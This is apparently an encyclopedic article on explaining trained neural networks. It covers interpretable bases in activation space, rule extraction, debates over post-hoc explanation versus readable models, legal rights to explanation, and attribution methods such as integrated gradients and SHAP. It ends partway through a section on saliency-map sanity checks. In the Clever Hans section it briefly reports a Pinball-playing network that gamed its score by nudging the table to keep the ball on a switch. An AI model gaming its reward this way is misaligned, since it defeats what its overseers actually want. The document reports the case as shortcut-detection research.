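# Explaining black-box neural networks after training, and the search for an interpretable basis

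## What makes a trained network a black box, and what a basis is

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. Such networks can sort photographs, translate text and write computer programs. Anyone with a trained network can measure how often it is right, but a person cannot read the reasons for an output from the weights, which may number in the billions. Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to find those reasons after training, without changing the network. In one branch, researchers study the network's internal activity and look for a set of directions, loosely called an interpretable basis, along which that activity matches things people can name, such as car doors or French text.

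### Weights and activations

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone. If x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights and b the list of constants, a whole layer computes

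a = ReLU(Wx + b)

and the list a is the layer's activation vector for that input. The next layer takes a as its own input, and so on up to the last layer, whose numbers are the output: in an image classifier, one score for each kind of object.

For each input, a layer's activation vector has D numbers, one per neuron, and marks a point in a D-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images through the 2010s, each layer applies the same D weight patterns (filters) at every position of the image and so produces a three-dimensional block of numbers. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) follow the usual practice of treating each position in the block as its own point in a D-dimensional space, so one photograph contributes many activation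 vectors, each describing roughly one patch. A language model likewise has one activation vector per layer for each token, a word or piece of a word.

Anyone who has the model on their own machine can inspect all of these numbers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses "black box" for a predictor whose reasoning people cannot understand and whose outcome gives no clue to why it came out that way. A network with published weights can therefore still be a black box, though not in the engineering sense, which often means a device whose casing nobody can open.

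There are stricter and looser standards for what counts as understanding a model, and which to use is a matter of choice. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict one called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A person can do this for a formula with ten weights but not for a network with millions. Even someone who finished the arithmetic for such a network would have reproduced its output without learning what any of the intermediate numbers represent.

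Chris Olah's informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains that last difficulty by comparing a network to a compiled computer program. The weights are like the raw machine instructions, without the programmer's variable names, and the activations are like the program's memory. A reader can't tell what a line such as y = x + 5 means without knowing what x and y are, and the same is true of weights. A weight of 0.7 between neuron 31 in one layer and neuron 208 in the next means that activity in neuron 31 pushes neuron 208 up. That might amount to "wheels are evidence of a car", or to something nobody has a word for, depending on what the activity of the two neurons represents. Understanding the weights therefore requires understanding the activations first.

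Nobody can understand a network by trying every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Reverse engineers of ordinary software have the same problem, and they solve it by reading the code, which is finite, and by dividing the memory into variables they can think about one at a time. Olah concludes that, except in a few special cases, people interpreting networks must also break activations into pieces that can be understood independently. The analogy is weakest here, because nobody designs variables into a network as programmers do into software. Whether training produces comparable pieces is an empirical question.

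### Kinds of explanation

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish explaining an existing black box from designing a transparent model in the first place, typically a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Lipton doubts that these forms are inherently readable, since a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He grants that post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce predictive performance, but advocates of readable models refuse to accept an opaque model in exchange for that performance. Lipton also warns that an explanation tuned to satisfy its audience can be plausible but misleading.

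Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from the model, but adds that the division is not absolute. The search for an interpretable basis, for example, combines the two. It is post-hoc in its timing because it happens after training, but its goal is a kind of transparency that Lipton calls decomposability, where each part of the model has an intuitive meaning.

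Explanations also differ in scope. Guidotti and colleagues call an explanation of a single decision local and an account of the model's whole logic global. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants a local explanation of that refusal, while a regulator wants a global account of how the model treats applicants. A saliency map is a local explanation that is easily mistaken for a global one. It highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the score for a class, and Lipton points out that moving a single pixel may yield a very different map. A direction in activation space, by contrast, is the same vector for every input, although the amount of activity along it depends on the input.

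Some explanation methods work entirely from outside the network, by feeding in inputs and recording outputs. For instance, one can train a small decision tree to copy a network's answers and report its fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define as the copy's accuracy when the black box's predictions are treated as the correct answers. This procedure does not depend on the type of model being copied. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls such methods model-agnostic, in contrast to model-specific methods, which work only on a particular type of model. The weakness of working from outside is that very different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, so a tree that agreed with the network on every test case might still reach its answers in an unrelated way.

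Methods that read activations and weights can in principle tell such mechanisms apart. But the later layers may not use a pattern, even if it is easy to detect in the activations.

### Reading an activation in a different basis

A layer of two neurons is enough to show the simple geometry behind the search for directions. Suppose that for some image patch the neurons have the values 1.6 and 1.2, so the activation vector is x = (1.6, 1.2). The values are measured before any ReLU, so other patches may give negative ones. Someone who reads the neurons one by one sees that both are active and may well conclude that the patch contains two things.

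Suppose further that in this layer the concept "car" corresponds to the direction d₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the concept "red" to d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so they specify only an orientation. The extent of x along a direction is its projection onto that direction. For a direction of length 1, this is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

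x · d₁ = 1.6 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2

x · d₂ = 1.6 × (−0.6) + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0

In the new basis the coordinates are (2, 0). The patch contains a car and no red at all. Two neurons fired because the direction for "car" runs diagonally between their axes. The same two directions give equally different readings of other activations:

| Neuron values | Coordinates along d₁ and d₂ | Concepts present |
|---|---|---|
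| (1.6, 1.2) | (2, 0) | car only |
| (0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) | car and red |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | car and red |

In the last row a single neuron fires and both concepts are present, so counting active neurons can mislead in either direction.

The change of basis loses no information, since 2 × d₁ + 0 × d₂ returns (1.6, 1.2) exactly. Because d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and meet at a right angle (their inner product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0), switching to them rotates the axes by about 37 degrees, which preserves all lengths and distances. Rewriting the weights that take x as their input to suit the new coordinates would give the same outputs.

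All of this is equally true of a rotation by 12 degrees, by 73, or by any other angle, so there are infinitely many rotations to choose from. There is more freedom in higher dimensions, because a rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 independent angles, which is 130,816 for a layer of 512 neurons. Geometry alone doesn't determine which rotation to prefer, so we need another criterion.

Human labels can provide an interpretable basis. If people have marked which patches show cars, a researcher can train a linear classifier to separate those patches from the rest, and use the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the direction for "car". Doumanoglou and colleagues proposed in 2023 to rely on sparsity instead of labels. In a good basis, a patch from a photograph of a red car should register as car but not as plane or sky, and as red but not as white, so only a few of its coordinates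 should exceed their thresholds. They therefore search for the rotation that makes this true of as many patches as possible.

Any single activation can meet the sparsity criterion, because some rotation always aligns an axis with that activation. The criterion becomes informative when one fixed rotation makes thousands of different activations sparse. Even then, sparsity doesn't show that a coordinate is interpretable, so someone still has to check whether the patches that score high on it have anything recognisable in common.

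The ReLU makes the neurons' own axes special because it acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on how a concept's direction lines up with those axes. For example, it turns the activation of a purely red patch, (−0.6, 0.8), into (0, 0.8). The coordinates along d₁ and d₂ are then (0.48, 0.64), so a trace of "car" has appeared in a patch that had none. If "red" had pointed along the positive axis of one neuron, the activation would have come through unchanged. Olah argues that activation functions often encourage concepts to line up with neurons for this reason, and calls such axes a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that only some layers have one. Concepts also don't always line up with neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

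### When a basis is really a dictionary

In linear algebra, a basis of a D-dimensional space contains exactly D directions, none of which is a combination of the others, so every activation vector has exactly one set of coordinates. The neuron axes and the pair d₁, d₂ both meet this definition. Interpretability researchers use the term less strictly. Doumanoglou and colleagues, for example, allow a set of concept detectors to have directions that are not perpendicular and that number more or fewer than D. If there are fewer than D, they leave part of each activation undescribed.

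A set of more than D directions is called a dictionary, and an activation's coordinates in it are not unique. Suppose we add a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1) for "sky", to the pair above. The activation (0, 1) now has two exact descriptions: 0.6 of "car" plus 0.8 of "red", or 1 of "sky". Any method that uses a dictionary needs a rule for choosing between such descriptions, usually by picking the one with fewer active elements. Researchers accept this ambiguity chiefly because of the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

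When directions are not perpendicular, taking the inner product with a concept's direction also fails to measure the concept correctly. Suppose that "car" enters the activation along s = (0.8, 0.6), while some unrelated variation, such as brightness, enters along (1, 0). A patch with 2 units of car and 3 of brightness has the activation (4.6, 1.2). Its inner product with s is 4.4 instead of 2, because brightness contributes 2.4. The vector w = (0, 1.67) removes this error because it is perpendicular to the brightness direction and its inner product with s is approximately 1. Its inner product with the activation is therefore approximately 2.

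Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call s the encoding direction of the concept and w its decoding direction. Researchers use the decoding direction to find where in an image the concept is present. To find out whether the concept affects the prediction, they need the encoding direction, because they shift the activation along it and measure how the output changes. In the rotation example, a single vector could serve as both only because the directions were all at right angles to each other. A trained network doesn't come with a list of either kind of vector, so researchers have to infer them.

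It is not settled whether there is a definite set of directions to infer, although the vocabulary implies that there is. An element of such a set is called a "feature", a notion that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes as central yet elusive. Olah finds it surprisingly hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then a detector for "car or cat" qualifies as much as a detector for "car", and there is no reason to prefer one direction over another. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, which assumes that such units exist. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, disputes a strong version of that assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

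After three decades of trying to explain trained networks, researchers have not settled whether the right units for interpreting them are the neurons that the architecture provides, some other set of directions that researchers must find, or no fixed set of directions at all.

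## Why people set out to explain trained networks, and the case against it, 1990s to 2019

The researchers who first tried to explain trained networks wanted to convert them into decision trees or lists of if-then rules, which were already familiar as programs that people could read. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) dates the start of this work to the late 1980s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed it in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and warned that people might never get the full benefit of neural networks without some way of explaining them.

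### Rules from networks

Andrews and colleagues classified the methods partly by how much of the network's internal structure they use. As *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) summarises the scheme, a decompositional method extracts rules for every output and hidden neuron (a hidden neuron lies between input and output). A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs.

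Craven and Shavlik had found that one common way of writing rules neuron by neuron gave rule sets far too complex to understand. Their mid-1990s algorithm TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, instead grows a decision tree from the network's classifications of examples. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each branch receives only a fraction of the training examples. TREPAN generates more examples that satisfy the conditions along the branch and uses the network to label them, so it can consider at least 1,000 examples before every split.

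It also chooses which branch to extend next. The priority of a branch is the fraction of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the fraction of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of inputs reach, with disagreement on 30% of them, scores 0.12 and goes ahead of one that 10% reach with disagreement on half, which scores 0.05. Craven and Shavlik stopped every tree at 15 internal nodes so that a person could still read it, and compared the results with trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the data:

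| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly learned ones on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were less accurate than the networks on every task, and on promoters the tree and the network gave different answers for one test case in seven. The networks were easy to copy, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons.

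In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun used validity interval analysis, which can verify that a rule is consistent with a network. Craven and Shavlik objected that he had no way to search for a short set of such rules.

Two decades later the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started a large programme to fund research on explanation. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recall that DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the intended user was an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wrote that such a user would want to know why a system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how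 to correct an error. An analyst could get useful answers to most of these questions without learning what any neuron represents. DARPA also funded work beyond post-hoc methods. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, include new kinds of explainable model among the programme's goals, along with better interfaces and research on the psychology of explanation.

### What an explanation is for

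So many people were producing explanations that it was no longer obvious they all wanted the same thing. Lipton reviewed the literature in 2016 and found five aims: trust, causal knowledge, confidence that a model will still work when conditions change, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair or ethical decisions. He thought some of these aims were confused. For example, if trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough test result should provide it without an explanation.

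According to Lipton, the aims all involve a mismatch between the score that training optimises and what people care about once the model is in use. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to choose productive staff ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a number to maximise. People ask for an explanation when they can't express what they want as a number. Lipton concluded that anyone who claims a post-hoc method makes a model interpretable should name the objective and give evidence that the method achieves it.

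Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, used this mismatch to argue that explanation is necessary when people have not fully specified the problem. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and allow for it, but nobody can do the same for a kind of discrimination they have not thought of. In their view, no explanation is needed where the specification is complete enough or mistakes do little harm. Their examples are sorting post by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers have studied and validated so well that people trust it without an explanation.

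They then propose three levels of evidence that an explanation is good. Application-grounded evaluation uses real experts on their real task. For example, doctors might use the explanations when making diagnoses, and the researcher would check whether they make fewer errors, ideally against a baseline of explanations written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. In one such test, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a measurable proxy such as the size of a tree or the number of active elements.

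The easiest of these levels uses a stand-in for human understanding, and it depends on the other two because a stand-in is worth optimising only if someone has already shown that it tracks that understanding. The sparsity criterion for choosing a rotation, described in the previous section, is one such stand-in. Three years later, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) still warned that researchers' unverified intuitions could mislead them, and calls for problem-driven interpretability in 2025 and 2026 renewed the demand for evidence from real tasks.

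### Shortcuts, oversight and science

The best-known demonstration that a good test score can hide a bad method is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The researchers then used an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to divide each model's score among the pixels of a photograph. The relevant pixels for the deep network were on the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector model were mostly in the lower left corner, over a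 small line of text naming the source of the picture.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's hardly moved. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from car to horse. Test accuracy could not expose the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. The cutting and pasting proves that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. It requires no explanation method, but without the heatmap nobody would have known what to cut.

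The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others, and the network had learned to identify aeroplanes partly from their padding, which was mostly plain blue. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only after they had computed heatmaps for the whole collection, grouped similar ones automatically and looked at each group. Changing the style of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

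Shortcuts matter more when a system outperforms the people supervising it, since they can't simply compare its decisions with their own. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that testing alone can't establish that a complex system is safe, because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. Lapuschkin and colleagues give a small example of a network that played the video game Pinball better than human players. As training went on, the heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and stopped highlighting the flippers. When the researchers watched those games, they saw the network move the ball next to a switch and nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch, scoring indefinitely. A real machine would have shut down after a few such nudges. A patient spectator could have noticed this trick without a heatmap, but watching isn't enough when a system's actions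 are too many or too difficult for a supervisor to follow.

Scientists look inside models for a different reason, to search for patterns they don't already know. Craven and Shavlik already gave this as a motive for TREPAN, and two of their four tasks concerned DNA. But a model learns associations, and it takes further work to find out what causes them. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. Someone who took the model as a guide to biology would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a hospital that used it to decide who needs urgent care would withdraw the treatment that had kept those patients alive. The explanation supplied a hypothesis, which someone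 who knew how hospitals work had to interpret.

### Contesting a decision

Someone refused credit by an algorithm wants to know whether the refusal rested on a mistake and how to challenge it. Lipton argued in 2016 that an explanation is useful for this purpose only if it makes falsifiable claims and gives the person a way to dispute them. He found little published work on the problem, which became more pressing when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in the European Union in 2018. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

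For years it was unclear how much information that meant, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

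The word "actually" matters because a plausible story about a credit score would not meet that standard if the score had come about in another way. But by running the model repeatedly, a company can work out how different data would have changed the outcome, even if no one understands how the model works inside.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies where other EU law does not already provide it. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Shortly before Article 86's application date of 2 August 2026, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (The National Law Review,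 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so its own date appears unchanged, but the right depends on the high-risk category and may be hard to use before the rest of the regime applies.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the whole approach is a mistake for decisions like these. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) starts from what researchers usually meant by an explanation at the time: a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's answers, as TREPAN's trees do. If people could read the simpler model and it always agreed with the black box, they would have no reason to keep the black box. So if they still need the black box, the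 explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains.

This objection doesn't hold as stated, because anyone who can run both the original model and the explanatory one on an applicant's data can see whether they agree about that applicant, and discard the explanation if they don't. Rudin's more serious objection is that the two models can make the same predictions from different variables. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she used, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. It would then be false to explain the first model's predictions by race, because that model never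 used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, a question that comparing the two models' outputs can't settle.

An explanation may also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how the network uses it.

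None of this would persuade a hospital or a court to give up a black box that made better predictions. Rudin therefore also argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

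error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On records from Broward County in Florida, CORELS found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors, made about as many errors of each kind as these rules did. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error.

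The COMPAS result is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks. Rudin herself says experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from using a secret formula. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, yet readable models did just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing algorithms did.

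Rudin suggests that this might happen often because a finite set of data usually permits many different models that are almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them and they vary enough, at least one is likely to be simple. She presents this as a suspicion, not a theorem, and admits that finding the simple model can be computationally hard. She proposes that nobody be allowed to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well.

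### The replies, and where the dispute stood in 2026

Rudin's argument depends on having a readable model to switch to. For images, she offers a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training set, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. A person can follow the addition, but the network learns its own measure of similarity, which is as hard to read as before. For a model that translates, writes code and answers questions about law, nobody has a set of rules that can do all of this. Lipton had already objected in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system that could match people on complex tasks.

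Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's view of post-hoc methods but concedes that one cannot replace a large language model with a decision tree. He mainly criticizes methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature of the input contributed to a single prediction. The scores can change greatly when the input changes slightly, and someone who challenges them is challenging an approximation, not the model. He proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents and leaving the reasoning and the decision to a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts have drawn up in advance. A claimant refused a benefit could then dispute a particular link in the diagram. Leonelli acknowledges that turning free text reliably into the diagram's variables is an unsolved problem, and a mistake there would enter the reasoning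 as a fact.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further than Leonelli and deny that language models are an exception. They require that each concept have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, that the output depend only on those concepts, and that the concepts combine in ways simple enough for the user to follow. They report language models that meet these conditions and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. The main reply to Rudin fails if that result holds for the largest general-purpose systems, but a match between equivalent models doesn't yet establish this.

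The other reply concerns methods that work inside the network. Rudin's first step assumes that an explanation is a separate model fitted to the network's answers. But when researchers interpret a direction in activation space, they are making a claim about the network's own activity, which they can test by changing that activity. In the recidivism example, if the model represents race internally, they could remove that information. If no prediction changed, they would have good reason to doubt that the model relies on race. Two of the objections still apply in a different form. When researchers describe activations with a dictionary that only approximates them, the dictionary is itself a second model, and the part it leaves out may be the part that mattered. And a complete account of how a network reached a decision would still not establish that the decision was justified, a point Leonelli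 makes about post-hoc methods generally.

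## Explaining single predictions by their inputs, 2013 to 2024

By the time Rudin published her objection to simpler models that imitate a black box, many researchers were instead explaining neural networks one prediction at a time. They took a prediction, such as "dog" for one photograph, and scored each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, by how much it contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, calls this "attribution" and distinguishes it from explanation in general, which also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals.

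### Gradients and heatmaps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the scores are obvious. If a classifier's score for a class were a linear function of the pixels, S(I) = w · I + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to any particular photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it, with the weights

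w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the rates. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the rate at each pixel.

To test whether such maps locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues turned them into boxes and entered the 2013 localisation contest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses per photograph, they failed on 46.4% of the test set, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without object positions.

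A gradient describes small changes only, which is misleading once an input has had its full effect. Suppose that a score f(x) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be zero without x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

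IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With several inputs, the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

More than one method satisfies completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight-line path of integrated gradients with a different path, and its attributions are still complete. The 2017 paper claimed that only integrated gradients satisfied its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples, and gives new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

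Pixel maps had a more visible defect. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, some of them looked almost the same for "cat" as for "dog", much as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. For each channel k of that layer, they average the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions (i, j), then use the averages to weight the channels' activations A:

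αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢⱼ

heat at (i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖᵢⱼ)

The second sum is the inner product of one patch's activation vector with the vector α. Grad-CAM therefore projects every patch onto a single direction in activation space, which it computes separately for each image and class. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the VGG networks common at the time, but it separates the cat from the dog. On one VGG network, Grad-CAM's top prediction of an object's location was wrong for 56.5% of photographs, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps.

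### LIME and SHAP

Gradients require access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that works on any classifier. It creates many variants z of the input, for instance by deleting words from a sentence or covering segments of a photograph, and records the model's output f(z) for each. It then fits a linear model g with few non-zero coefficients by minimising

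Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where the weight π(z) is larger for variants that are closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. They depend on which variants the program happens to draw and on how quickly π falls with distance, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this uncertainty is too large to ignore.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The n inputs are the players. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have baseline values, or an average over values from the training data. The Shapley value of input i is

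φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of i over all orders, and the values are complete in the same sense as integrated gradients. Twenty inputs already have over a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

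An example with two inputs shows how much information the average loses. Suppose one bank refuses a loan if the applicant has both a low income and high debts, while another refuses if the applicant has either. An applicant with both problems is the input (1, 1), the baseline is an applicant with neither, and an output of 1 means a refusal.

| Rule | Output for (0, 0) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Shapley values |
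|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: refuse if both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| OR: refuse if either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. Under AND, income adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. Under OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also averages 0.5. Debt gets 0.5 in both cases too. The two banks' explanations are therefore identical, even though the applicant needs to fix only one problem at the first bank and both at the second.

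Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish AND from OR. If we extend AND to intermediate values as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, it gives each input 0.5 for both rules. By contrast, the plain gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR, where changing one input alone has no effect.

### Counterfactuals and training examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with lower debts you would have received the loan". A program searches for the input closest to the real one that gets the other outcome. This distinguishes the two banks, because the nearest successful applicant differs in one respect under AND and in two under OR. Usually several changes would reverse the decision, and the smallest may be useless to the applicant, such as being ten years older.

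Influence functions trace a prediction to the training examples instead of the inputs. They estimate, without retraining the model, how its error on a test case would change if one training example had counted slightly more. The estimate is −gᵀH⁻¹h, where g and h are the gradients of the error on the test case and on the training example with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For deep networks H is enormous, so researchers have to approximate it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that influence functions, like other post-hoc attributions, can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimises only the prediction.

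### Explanations of networks with random weights

Heatmaps look convincing when they outline the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps would look different if the network had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier that scored well on ImageNet, with random numbers one block at a time, from the output back to the input. After 17 steps, no learned weights remained. At each step, they recomputed the maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps.

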